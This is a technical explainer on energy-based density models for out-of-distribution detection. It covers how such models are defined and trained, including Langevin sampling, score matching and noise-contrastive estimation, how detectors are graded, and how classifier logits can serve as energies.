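# Energy-based density models for out-of-distribution detection, and how they extrapolate

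## What are an energy-based model and an out-of-distribution input?

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from any other distribution. A neural network trained to sort photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also sort a photograph of a house number into one of those ten, often with high confidence. OOD detection is the task of flagging such inputs so that nobody acts on the network's answer.

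An energy-based model (EBM) uses a function, usually a neural network, that takes an input and returns a single number, the energy. Training lowers the energy of inputs like the training data relative to the energy of other inputs, so a detector can flag high-energy inputs as out-of-distribution. The energy also defines a probability density, which is the basis for trusting it as a detector.

### Density, and Bishop's proposal

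A probability density describes how a continuous quantity spreads its probability over its possible values. If a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.1, its density is 10 throughout that interval, which is too large to be a probability. The probability of landing in a region is the integral of the density over that region, so the chance of landing between 0.02 and 0.05 is 10 × 0.03 = 0.3. As Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explains in the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a single exact value has zero width and therefore zero probability. The same holds for images, which are points in a space with one axis per pixel value. The density at one image is meaningful only in comparison with the density at others. Much of the literature calls the logarithm of this density the log-likelihood of the input.

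In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), Bishop proposed fitting a density to the training inputs and refusing to predict wherever that density is low. Engineers in industry had difficulty showing that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and inputs unlike the training data were an important potential source of errors. Bishop applied the method to monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once.

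Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, explain the intuition behind the rule, which is that the classifier probably had too few training examples in a low-density region to make a reliable decision there. Bishop's own test was small. According to Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the model learned from four classes, with 16 numbers describing each input, and detected data from a fifth. They suspect that this success was a coincidence or was partly due to the low dimension of the data.

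Bishop's rule can fail in three ways. The fitted density can be inaccurate near the training data, because the data are few or the fit is poor. It can be inaccurate far from the data, where a neural network still returns a number but no nearby training examples constrain it. The rule can also fail when the density is exactly right, because being improbable under one distribution is not the same as coming from another.

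### From energies to densities

Song and Kingma (2021), in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*, define the density of an EBM as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

The exponential makes every value positive. Dividing by the normalising constant Z, which is the integral of the exponential over all possible inputs, makes the density integrate to one. The minus sign gives low-energy inputs high densities.

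For example, let E(x) = |x| for every real number x. The area under exp(−|x|) is 2, so Z = 2.

| x | Energy E(x) | exp(−E(x)) | Density p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.184 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0012 |

Each extra unit of energy divides the density by e, about 2.72. The last column is the column before it divided by 2, and dividing by the same positive number cannot change the order. In logarithms, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, where log Z is the same for every x. A threshold on the density is therefore a threshold on the energy. Here, p(x) falls below 0.05 when E(x) rises above about 2.3. A detector can therefore use the energy directly without estimating Z, as Elflein (2021) notes in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*.

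The absolute level of an energy is arbitrary. Adding 5 to E(x) everywhere divides Z by e⁵ and leaves the density unchanged, so energies from two separately trained models can't be compared without computing both normalising constants.

The normalising constant Z can rarely be computed exactly for images. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a grid with only two values per number would already have 2³⁰⁷² points, roughly 1 followed by 925 zeros. Z can be ignored during detection, but it is harder to ignore during training because it changes whenever the network's parameters change. Researchers are still working on this problem. *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood* (2025) adds a trainable parameter solely to estimate Z.

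Z also has to be finite. Suppose the energy in the table rose to 6 and stayed there for every x beyond that point. Then exp(−E(x)) would stay at 0.0025 all the way to infinity, the area under it would be infinite, and the model would not define a density. One could still rank inputs by that energy and set a threshold, but the ranking would not correspond to a probability distribution. Song and Kingma therefore allow any regression function as the energy, as long as it is normalisable in principle. For images this condition is mild, because pixel values have a fixed range and exp(−E(x)) has a finite integral over a bounded box for any continuous energy. On unbounded inputs, whether the model defines a density depends on how the energy behaves far from the data.

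### Models with a density, half a density and none

EBMs are attractive mainly because the energy function can be chosen freely. Other density models restrict the choice of function so that their density can be computed exactly.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, predicts an image one value at a time, each from the values before it: p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂), and so on. Each factor is a normalised distribution over a single value, so the product is normalised too.

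A normalising flow, such as Glow, uses an invertible function f to map the input to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and corrects for how much f stretches the space. In one dimension, if f(x) = 2x and the simple density is q, then p(x) = 2 · q(2x). In many dimensions, the determinant of a matrix of derivatives replaces the factor 2. Designers pick layers whose determinant is easy to compute, and Elflein points out that this limits what each layer can express. Variational autoencoders (VAEs), a third popular family, give a computable lower bound on the log-likelihood rather than its exact value.

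An EBM gives the density up to the unknown factor 1/Z, but a generative adversarial network (GAN) does not give even an unnormalized density. Its generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. This makes a GAN an implicit model in the sampling sense, meaning that we can draw images from it but have no formula for the density of a given image. Nalisnick and colleagues left GANs out of their comparison because evaluating a GAN's likelihood was an open problem. GAN-based detectors therefore need another score. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes one approach, which searches for the random input whose generated image is closest to the test image and treats the remaining difference as evidence that the test image is out-of-distribution.

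A classifier can also supply an energy. For K classes, it outputs K numbers called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so logits of 5, 2 and 1 become 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. This resembles the formula for an EBM, except that the sum runs over the K classes, whereas Z runs over every possible input. The probabilities add up to one for any input, and there is no "none of these" option. Many classifiers are ReLU networks, in which each unit computes max(0, input), leaving positive numbers unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. A function built from these units and linear steps is made up of affine pieces, like a sheet of paper with straight creases.

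### What counts as foreign

In semantic shift, the test data contain classes that the training data lacked, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given an image of a fox. A pencil drawing of a dog is an example of covariate shift, in which the classes are the same but their appearance has changed through style, lighting or image quality. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on ensembles of detectors, counts only semantic shift as OOD. Under that definition, the drawn dog is ID because the classifier ought to recognise it. Valdenegro-Toro uses a wider definition of OOD that also includes dogs that look very different from those in the training set, such as missing breeds.

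The choice of definition matters especially for density models. A density fitted to images without labels may well be low for both the drawing and the fox. Flagging the drawing is a false alarm under the narrow definition but a success under the wide one.

Researchers also separate near from far OOD data. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) calls OOD data near when the new classes resemble the training classes in meaning, and far when they are very different. In *COOkeD*, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also differ in appearance. According to both papers, near-OOD data should be harder to detect. Covariate shift also varies in degree, which *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling* illustrates with variants of the ImageNet photo collection, including ImageNet-C (artificial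 corruptions) and ImageNet-R (stylised renderings).

An outlier is not always OOD. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes OOD detection from anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that differ strongly from the other data. Those inputs may be rare members of the training distribution, such as a hairless cat among other cats, and their presence doesn't require a distribution shift.

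Most experiments use a few public image datasets:

- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels.
- SVHN: colour photographs of house numbers, also 32 × 32.
- MNIST: handwritten digits in grey, 28 × 28.
- FashionMNIST: items of clothing in grey, also 28 × 28.
- ImageNet: a much larger collection of photographs, commonly used with 1,000 classes.

The usual experiment trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another in the same format. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, Valdenegro-Toro lists CIFAR-100, a related dataset with a hundred classes, as near out-of-distribution data, and MNIST and FashionMNIST as far. If the two datasets share classes, experimenters have to remove the images in those classes first. A particularly common pairing is CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Several kinds of density model trained on CIFAR-10 give SVHN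 images the higher likelihood, even though a person could easily tell a house number from a CIFAR-10 image such as a horse.

### How to grade a detector

A detector needs a score and a threshold. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) accept an input if its negative energy exceeds the threshold and flag it otherwise. They set the threshold using only in-distribution (ID) data, so that a high fraction of ID inputs pass. This is sensible because nobody can collect examples of everything the detector might later encounter.

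Suppose a test uses 1,000 ID images and 200 OOD images, with the threshold at the point where 95% of the ID images pass.

| | Accepted as ID | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ID images | 950 | 50 |
| 200 OOD images | 60 | 140 |

FPR95, the false positive rate at this threshold, is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts. Here it is 60 out of 200, or 30%. Lower is better. Accepted OOD images count as false positives because Liu and colleagues treat ID as the positive class.

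AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a fixed threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input gets a more ID-like score than a random OOD input. If three ID images have energies of 1, 2 and 4 and two OOD images have energies of 3 and 5, the ID image has the lower energy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

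AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Recall is the share of ID images that the detector accepts, 95% in the table. Precision is the share of accepted images that are ID, here 950 out of 1,010, or 94%. Precision depends on the ratio of ID to OOD images in the test set, so an AUC-PR figure is hard to interpret without knowing that ratio. With 2,000 OOD images and the same error rates, the detector would accept 600 of them and precision would drop to 61%, while FPR95 would still be 30%.

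FPR95 and AUROC can rank two detectors differently. Liu and colleagues compared an energy score with softmax confidence on one CIFAR-10 classifier, using SVHN as the out-of-distribution data. The energy score had a better FPR95 (35.6% against 48.5%) but a worse AUROC (0.910 against 0.919). FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones that nobody would use in practice.

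Authors also use different conventions, and the signs are easy to mix up. Valdenegro-Toro makes OOD the positive class and at one point states that OOD inputs usually get lower energy, while Liu and colleagues report the reverse for the same formula. Swapping the positive class and negating the score together leaves AUROC unchanged but changes FPR95, which then measures the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs.

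## How is an energy function fitted to a dataset?

Most methods for training an EBM approximate maximum likelihood, which means choosing the network's parameters to maximise the density of the training data. Only differences between energies affect the density, so the training data must have low energy relative to all other inputs. This comparison enters the loss through the normalising constant Z, and the training methods differ mainly in how they avoid computing Z.

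### The likelihood gradient

Write θ for the network's parameters. The negative log-density of an input is E(x) + log Z, so the loss to minimise is

L(θ) = (average of E(x) over the data) + log Z.

A gradient step needs the derivative of both terms with respect to θ. Automatic differentiation handles the first. For the second, calculus gives

∂ log Z / ∂θ = −∫ [exp(−E(x)) / Z] · ∂E(x)/∂θ dx.

The bracket is the model's own density, so the integral is an average over samples from the model. Together,

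∂L/∂θ = (average of ∂E/∂θ over the data) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over the model's samples).

A gradient descent step on this loss lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of inputs the model currently generates. When the model's samples have the same distribution as the data, the two averages cancel and training stops. The formula no longer contains Z, but it requires samples from the model at every step.

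For example, the energy E(x) = θx²/2 describes a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/θ, and its derivative ∂E/∂θ is x²/2. If the data have mean zero and variance 4, and θ starts at 1, the average of x²/2 is 2 over the data and 0.5 over the model's samples. The gradient of the log-likelihood (the loss with its sign flipped) is therefore −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. With a step size of 0.1, θ falls to 0.85 and the model's variance grows from 1 to about 1.18. The steps continue until θ reaches 1/4, where the model's variance equals the data's.

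Dai and Du (2026) show in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that nearly all the other training methods have a gradient of this form. Each method lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of "negative samples", and the methods differ mainly in where the negatives come from. This matters for out-of-distribution inputs because training can correct the energy only where data or negatives fall. Everywhere else, the network's architecture and initialisation determine the energy.

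Under exact maximum likelihood, negative samples are drawn from the model's own distribution. If the network gives low energy to a large region far from the data, samples appear there and the gradient raises the energy. If a region's total probability is 10⁻¹², training will almost certainly never draw a sample from it. This is usually harmless, because the energy there is usually high and a detector will flag the input whether its energy is 40 or 400. The exception is a region so small that its total probability is negligible even though its density is high. For example, a model could assign higher density to images of a single flat colour than to its training data and still almost never generate one.

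### Langevin sampling and contrastive divergence

The usual way to sample from an energy is Langevin dynamics. Start from some input x and repeat

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · ξ,

where η is a small step size, ∇E(x) is the gradient of the energy with respect to the input, and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance one. In the example above with θ = 1, the gradient at x = 3 is 3. A step with η = 0.1 moves x down to 2.7 and then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes this as a noisy descent on the energy. With small enough steps and enough of them, the chain spends its time in each region in proportion to the region's probability.

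"Enough" can mean thousands of steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, and every parameter update needs new samples. Contrastive divergence, which Hinton introduced in 2002, cuts this short:

1. Take a batch of training inputs.
2. Start a chain at each of them and run a few sampling steps, often just one. The end points are the negatives.
3. Update θ to lower the average energy of the training inputs and raise that of the negatives.
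4. Repeat with the next batch.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* describes a related method from 1983 for removing false memories from a Hopfield network, an early model of associative memory. The method raised the energy of the states that the network settled into on its own.

Contrastive divergence starts its sampling chains at the data and runs them only briefly, so they stay near the data. Dai and Du give a two-dimensional example in which the model has a spurious low-energy region far from any training point. Samples from the full model land in that region, but the short chains never reach it. This is especially serious for outlier detection, because nothing in training prevents a distant input from having a lower energy than the data.

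In their 2018 workshop paper *Implicit Generation and Generalization with Energy-Based Models*, Du and Mordatch scaled the method up to modern networks by starting chains from random noise instead. Since a short chain from noise rarely produces a realistic sample, they kept a replay buffer of past samples and continued from those, restarting only 5% from noise. A typical sample has therefore been through about 20 short rounds of sampling. They also limited how steeply the energy could change, using spectral normalisation, and penalised large energies to stop their absolute level from drifting.

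Starting the chains from noise lets the negative samples cover more of the space. If a low-energy region lies between the noise and the data, some chains will end up there, and training will then raise its energy. The negative samples still won't cover regions away from the chains' paths.

### Why short chains overrate outliers

*Mitigating Out-of-Distribution Data Density Overestimation in Energy-Based Models* (Kim and Ye, 2022) explains that training with this procedure stops when the sampler's output matches the data, whether or not the model's own distribution does. If the sampler is faulty, the energy function ends up with errors that exactly compensate for the sampler's.

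One demonstration uses data split equally between two narrow Gaussians on a line, centered at −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. After training with 40-step chains, the sampler reproduced both peaks almost perfectly. But the density defined by the energy had two wide peaks of very different heights, and it was higher in much of the empty space than at half of the data points.

The model's density can be wider than the data's because the sampler adds too little noise for the size of its gradient steps. The Langevin formula uses the step size to set the amount of noise, but practitioners take much larger gradient steps than the noise warrants because this gets a short chain to low energy faster. Kim and Ye prove that if the gradient step is too large by a factor of ρ, a converged chain samples from exp(−ρE) instead of exp(−E), which has sharper peaks. To match the data, the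 energy has to become flatter by the same factor, and the model can settle at a density proportional to p(x)^(1/ρ), where p is the true density. In the Gaussian example with ρ = 10, the samples have variance 1/(10θ), so training stops at θ = 1/40, where the samples have the data's variance of 4 but the model's density has variance 40.

Flattening alone would not hurt a detector, because raising every density to the same power leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged. But the heights are also wrong, which can change the ranking.

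A short chain slides into the nearest valley of the energy and stays there. The share of samples that end up in a valley depends on how many starting points lead into it and barely on its depth, so training barely corrects errors in depth. Suppose one peak of the density ends up ten times lower than the other. If the peaks were as narrow as the data, only points within 0.11 of the taller peak's centre would have a higher density than the centre of the lower one. With the wider peaks at ρ = 10, this is true of points up to 0.34 away, which is almost seven standard deviations of the data and far enough out that there are no data.

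The samples in a replay buffer come to resemble the data, but a sampling chain that starts from one of them still stays in the low-energy region where it started.

The problem gets worse in high dimensions, because nearly all random starting points lie at about the same distance from the origin. For example, a 28 × 28 image of uniform noise, with pixels between −1 and 1, is a point in 784 dimensions, and nearly all such points lie about 16 units from the origin. The energy only needs to slope downwards from this thin shell to the data. Kim and Ye point out that it can take any value in the rest of the space, which is most of it.

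Uniform Support Partitioning (USP) replaces random chains with a large set of points spread over the region where the model's density is high. It alternates between moving each point towards lower energy and pushing apart any two points that are closer than a set distance. It then estimates the model's average by weighting each point by exp(−E), so a deep valley counts for more than a shallow one, regardless of how the points reached them. To reduce computation, the version used for deep networks updates a random subset of the points at each step.

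They trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST and compared the FPR95, the share of outliers that it accepted (means of three runs):

| Outliers | Short-run Langevin | USP |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.7% | 2.2% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 50.6% | 1.8% |
| NotMNIST (letters) | 12.3% | 7.0% |
| Flat-colour images | 20.0% | 1.0% |
| Random noise | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The gain in the MNIST row is large, but Kim and Ye chose their models by FPR95 on validation images from MNIST and KMNIST, which a user who did not know what outliers to expect could not do. The gains are smaller but still clear on NotMNIST and the flat images, which are a fairer test. USP also has no proof of convergence. The diagnosis has held up better than the remedy, since the largest EBM of 2026 still uses short chains and a replay buffer.

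### Score matching

Score matching fits an EBM without sampling from it. It minimises the average squared difference between the model's score and the data's score, where the score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the input. An EBM's score is −∇E(x), because log Z is the same for every x and so has zero gradient.

The data's score is unknown, but Hyvärinen showed in 2005 that integration by parts removes it. Up to a constant, the loss equals

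J(θ) = average over the data of [½‖∇E(x)‖² − tr ∇²E(x)],

where the trace term tr ∇²E(x) adds up the curvature of the energy along every axis. A small gradient places the data where the energy is flat, and a large curvature makes those flat places the bottoms of valleys. For E(x) = θx²/2, the gradient is θx and the curvature is θ. With a data variance of 4, the loss is 2θ² − θ, which is smallest at θ = 1/4. That is the maximum-likelihood answer, and it took no samples from the model.

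The curvature term is slow to compute, taking 3,072 backward passes for a 32 × 32 colour image. Sliced score matching measures the curvature only along a random direction v, which takes one extra derivative computation and gives the right answer on average. Denoising score matching removes second derivatives entirely. It adds Gaussian noise to each training input and trains the downhill direction of the energy to point back towards the clean version. The model learns the energy of the noisy data, which approaches that of the clean data as the noise shrinks. Diffusion models, the standard image generators, use this method at many noise levels.

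The loss J depends on the energy only at the training points and immediately around them. Dai and Du show that contrastive divergence becomes score matching when it takes a single, vanishingly small Langevin step from the data, so score matching has the negatives closest to the data. With denoising, the loss depends on the energy farther out, but only as far as the added noise moves the data.

This locality causes an error even on the training distribution. Suppose the data form two well-separated clusters on a line, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1. In one dataset, each cluster holds half the points; in another, the left cluster holds 90%. Near the left cluster, the log-density is log w plus the log-density of a single Gaussian, where w is the cluster's share. Taking the gradient removes the constant log w, so the two datasets have almost identical scores wherever there are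 data.

The scores of the two mixtures do differ in the gap. At x = 0 the score is 0 for the even mixture and −4 for the uneven one. But the density there is about 0.0000015, and the score-matching loss weights each point by its density. If the data are split evenly and the model has the 90:10 weights, the total score-matching loss is less than 0.00001. The likelihood loss for the same mistake is about 0.51 per data point, so maximum likelihood would correct the model's weights quickly, while score matching would hardly change them.

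The relative depth of separate energy valleys is therefore close to arbitrary. One valley could sit several units above the other with almost no increase in the loss, and a detector's threshold might then reject a whole cluster of genuine data or accept outliers on the rim of the deeper valley.

OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models*, call this mode blindness. They varied the weight of one cluster between 0.2 and 0.8 and found nearly identical scores. To fix this, they have the model learn an energy for each of several noise levels, and an extra loss trains it to classify which level a noisy sample came from. The correct classification depends on the ratios of the densities at different levels, which change with the cluster weights. The classification loss alone has many solutions, because multiplying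 all the densities by the same function of x leaves their ratios unchanged. Adding denoising score matching leaves only the correct solution.

### Noise-contrastive estimation

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) also turns density estimation into classification, but with two classes: real data and artificial noise drawn from a known density pₙ. With equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier outputs p(x)/pₙ(x) as the odds that an input x is data. If the odds at some point are 3 to 1 and the noise density there is 0.05, the data density is 0.15.

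NCE builds the classifier out of the energy. With equal numbers of data and noise samples, its logit is

−E(x) − c − log pₙ(x),

where c is one extra trainable number. Ordinary logistic regression then fits E and c together. If the network can represent the true density and there are enough data, c converges to log Z, so NCE also recovers the constant that other methods avoid. A variant called ranking NCE hides one real input among many noise samples and trains the model to pick it out. There Z cancels and c is unnecessary.

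The noise determines where training corrects the energy. Dai and Du note that it must cover the data and should resemble them, because a classifier that can easily tell noise from data learns little about the data. This is a serious obstacle for images, because uniform pixel noise looks like television static, which the model can separate from photographs by smoothness alone. Photographs of house numbers are also smooth, and no negative sample resembles them, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 this way gets no signal about house numbers. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) leaves NCE out of its comparison because NCE assumes a noise distribution close to the data. One remedy is to train a normalising flow alongside the EBM to supply realistic noise.

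Dai and Du also describe a way to keep the likelihood loss and still avoid sampling from the model. It relies on the identity

log Z = min over τ of (τ + Z·exp(−τ) − 1).

Z now appears without a logarithm, so samples from any fixed distribution that covers the space give an unbiased estimate of Z. Training then adjusts τ and the energy together. The exponential can overflow when energies vary widely, and choosing the fixed distribution raises the same coverage problem as choosing the noise in NCE.

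### VERA and learned samplers

VERA, short for Variational Entropy Regularized Approximate maximum likelihood, trains a second network to produce the negatives. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced it in 2020. It starts from another formula for the normalising constant:

log Z = max over q of (average of −E(x) over samples from q + entropy of q).

Here q is any distribution, and its entropy measures how spread out it is. The first part favours samples with low energy and the second favours variety. The best q is the model's own distribution.

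Any distribution q gives a lower bound on log Z, equal to the average of −E(x) under q plus the entropy of q. The bound is exact only when q matches the model. For E(x) = x²/2, the true value of log Z is 0.92. A zero-mean Gaussian q with variance 1 matches the model and gives −0.5 + 1.42 = 0.92. A zero-mean Gaussian with variance 4 gives −2 + 2.11 = 0.11, which is too low.

Training alternates between improving the sampler q for the current energy and updating the energy with the likelihood gradient, using samples from q as the negatives. This takes much less compute than Langevin dynamics because one pass through the sampler gives a finished sample. The entropy of a neural sampler is hard to compute because it has no simple formula, so VERA uses a variational approximation.

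Training can stall if the sampler lags behind the energy. In the running example, with data variance 4 and θ = 1, suppose q is stuck at variance 4. Both averages in the gradient are then 2, so the gradient is zero and θ stays at the wrong value. Dai and Du point out that samplers trained with this objective also tend to miss some of the model's modes. If the energy has a spurious valley that q never enters, training doesn't raise the energy there. More training can close the gap between q and the model, unlike the gap left by short chains, but whether it does depends on how well q follows the changing energy.

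### What a GAN's discriminator measures

A GAN has much the same structure, with its generator in place of the sampler and its second network, the discriminator, in place of the energy. The discriminator D(x) estimates the probability that an input is real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) derives the best discriminator for a fixed generator. If p is the data density and g the generator's, then

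D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

and its logit is log p(x) − log g(x). A GAN is an implicit density model in this sense. It contains information about the density, but only as a ratio to another density that nobody can evaluate.

The ratio makes a poor outlier score. Where p = 0.3 and g = 0.1, D is 0.75 and the logit is 1.1. Where p = 10⁻⁹ and g = 10⁻¹², the logit is 6.9, so an input that almost never occurs in the data scores as far more likely to be real than a common one. Adding log g(x) to the logit would recover log p(x), but g is unknown.

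As the generator improves, the discriminator holds less information about the data density. When the generator's density g equals the data density p, the best D is 1/2 for every input in the data's range, and the logit is 0. In the 2014 derivation, the discriminator need not be defined where both densities are zero. An outlier detector has to judge exactly those inputs, and the discriminator's output on them depends only on the network.

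Adding an entropy term to the generator's objective makes the generator and discriminator together an EBM trained by maximum likelihood. The discriminator then ends up as an energy function equal to −log p(x) plus a constant.

Du and Mordatch noted that their loss has the same formula as the loss of the Wasserstein GAN, a GAN whose discriminator estimates a distance between distributions. In later work with Dai, Du treats the two losses as alike only in form. The Wasserstein generator's loss has no entropy term, so the generator does not sample from exp(−E), and the discriminator is not a log-density.

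### Training at scale in 2025 and 2026

The short-chain method is still used for small models. Zemouri (2026), in *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection*, trained an EBM on MNIST with ten-step Langevin runs, starting 95% of them from a replay buffer and 5% from noise. Zemouri also added an autoencoder that pulls the samples back towards digit-like images between two Langevin runs.

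For larger images, many researchers stopped using the model's own samples as negatives. Equilibrium Matching, from 2025, mixes each training image with Gaussian noise in a random proportion and trains a network to output the direction from the image towards the noise. The target shrinks to zero at the clean image. If the output is the gradient of an explicit energy, the model is an EBM that needs no sampling during training. The loss trains it only at points on the straight paths between images and noise. Dai and Du add that this is not maximum likelihood training, so exp(−E)/Z does not estimate the data density. Making the energy explicit also lowers image quality. The explicit-energy versions had Fréchet inception distances (FID) of 73.4 and 75.5. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. Energy Matching, also from 2025, combines a similar transport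 objective with contrastive training, but its image experiments stopped at 32 × 32 pixels. Other groups scaled up energies derived from classifiers.

In October 2026, Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, returned to contrastive training with the model's own samples and made it work on ImageNet at 256 × 256 and 512 × 512 pixels. Their energy function is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, and the total energy is the sum of outputs from three of its layers. The largest version has 609 million parameters. One training step at the lower resolution goes as follows:

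1. A pretrained autoencoder compresses each image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. All later steps use these compressed codes, called latents.
2. Each chain starts from a buffer of 16,000 past samples with probability 0.99, and otherwise from Gaussian noise.
3. The chain takes 40 Langevin steps. Clipping keeps every latent within a distance of 100 from the origin, a radius that contains over 99.99% of the training latents.
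4. The main loss lowers the energy of real latents, raises that of the chains' end points, and penalises the squares of both.
5. A sampler-matching loss adjusts the energy so that its own short chains reach low values and stay varied. It has the same two parts as VERA's sampler objective, with the distance to the nearest stored sample standing in for entropy.
6. An alignment loss makes the transformer's internal features resemble those of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, on real images only.

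In a smaller model, the alignment loss reduced the FID from 42.8 to 19.9. When the loss was also applied to the negatives, the FID fell only to 36.6, probably because DINOv2's features aren't very informative about partly formed images. Sampling accounts for about 80 of the roughly 95 forward-pass equivalents in each training step. The largest model still trained in about six days on four H200 chips, because it needed only 50,000 steps.

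The model reached an FID of 3.82. The best comparable diffusion transformer scored 5.90 without guidance and 1.42 with it. Guidance sharpens samples but requires extra computation. The result shows that contrastive EBMs can generate detailed images, which had long been in question.

It does not establish that the energy is an accurate log-density. The step size is 500 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, whereas correct Langevin noise for that step would have a standard deviation of about 32. In Kim and Ye's terms, ρ is 400,000, compared with 200 in their own short-chain FashionMNIST runs. This number is only a rough indication, because their formula assumes that the chains converge, and these do not. Running the chains for longer gives another reason for doubt, since extra steps would change nothing if the chains were already drawing from the data distribution. Going from 40 to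 60 steps improved the FID from 7.63 to 3.82, and going on to 80 worsened it to 4.72, as the images became more typical of their class and less varied.

The negatives also cover only part of the latent space. No chain leaves the ball of radius 100, and almost no training latent lies outside it, so the loss doesn't directly constrain the energy there. Inside the ball, 99% of the chains start from earlier samples, which Lee and colleagues describe as lying near the data, so an unfamiliar photograph can easily have a latent that no chain came close to. The energy of that latent then depends on how the transformer extrapolates from what it learned elsewhere.

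## Can an ordinary classifier supply the energy?

A classifier already turns every input into a list of logits, and those logits define an energy without any change to the network. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, treat the logit fₖ(x) for class k as a negative energy for the input and the label together:

p(x, k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Z.

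Adding this up over the K classes gives a density for the input alone, p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z, whose energy is

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

Dividing p(x, k) by p(x) cancels Z and leaves the ordinary softmax probability p(k | x). For logits of 5, 2 and 1, the exponentials sum to 158.5, so the energy is −log 158.5 = −5.07. The log-sum-exp is a smooth version of the maximum and exceeds the largest logit by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes, so an input has low energy when at least one of its logits is high.

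How well exp(−E) estimates density depends on how the network is trained. Grathwohl and colleagues fit the energy to the data while also training the network to classify. Liu and colleagues take the energy from a network trained only to classify, which requires far less computation.

### JEM trains the density too

Grathwohl and colleagues call their model JEM, for joint energy-based model. Its training objective is

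log p(x, k) = log p(x) + log p(k | x).

The first term is maximum likelihood for an EBM, so every training step runs Langevin chains and raises the energy of their end points. The second is the ordinary classification objective, which needs no sampling, so the errors of short chains don't enter it. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the same kind of network on log p(x | k) instead, its CIFAR-10 accuracy was 30.1%, against 92.9% for JEM.

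A standard classifier of the same type reaches 95.8% accuracy. Most of that gap comes from removing batch normalisation, a layer that makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its batch. Removing it alone raises the standard classifier's error from 4.2% to 6.4%.

The chains take 20 steps and usually start from a buffer of past samples. Each gradient step has size 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the steps are 20,000 times too large for the noise by Kim and Ye's measure. JEM's energy can therefore have the same errors as the energies of other short-chain EBMs.

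JEM does behave better than a plain classifier on some strange inputs. Grathwohl and colleagues started from noise and altered it until each network was over 90% confident that the image showed a car. The plain classifier's image still looked like noise, while JEM's contained recognisable parts of cars.

They also tested several detection scores on networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROCs, and its last row comes from Liu and colleagues, who used a different classifier. CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

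| Network and score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM, log p(x) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| JEM, steepness of log p(x) | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| JEM, softmax confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Plain classifier, softmax confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Plain classifier, energy | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The density that JEM learns is the worst of its detection scores on all three datasets. When a house number is paired with a CIFAR-10 image, the house number gets the higher density in a third of the pairs. The steepness score, which flags an input as out-of-distribution if the log-density changes rapidly around it, does better. So does softmax confidence, which does not use p(x).

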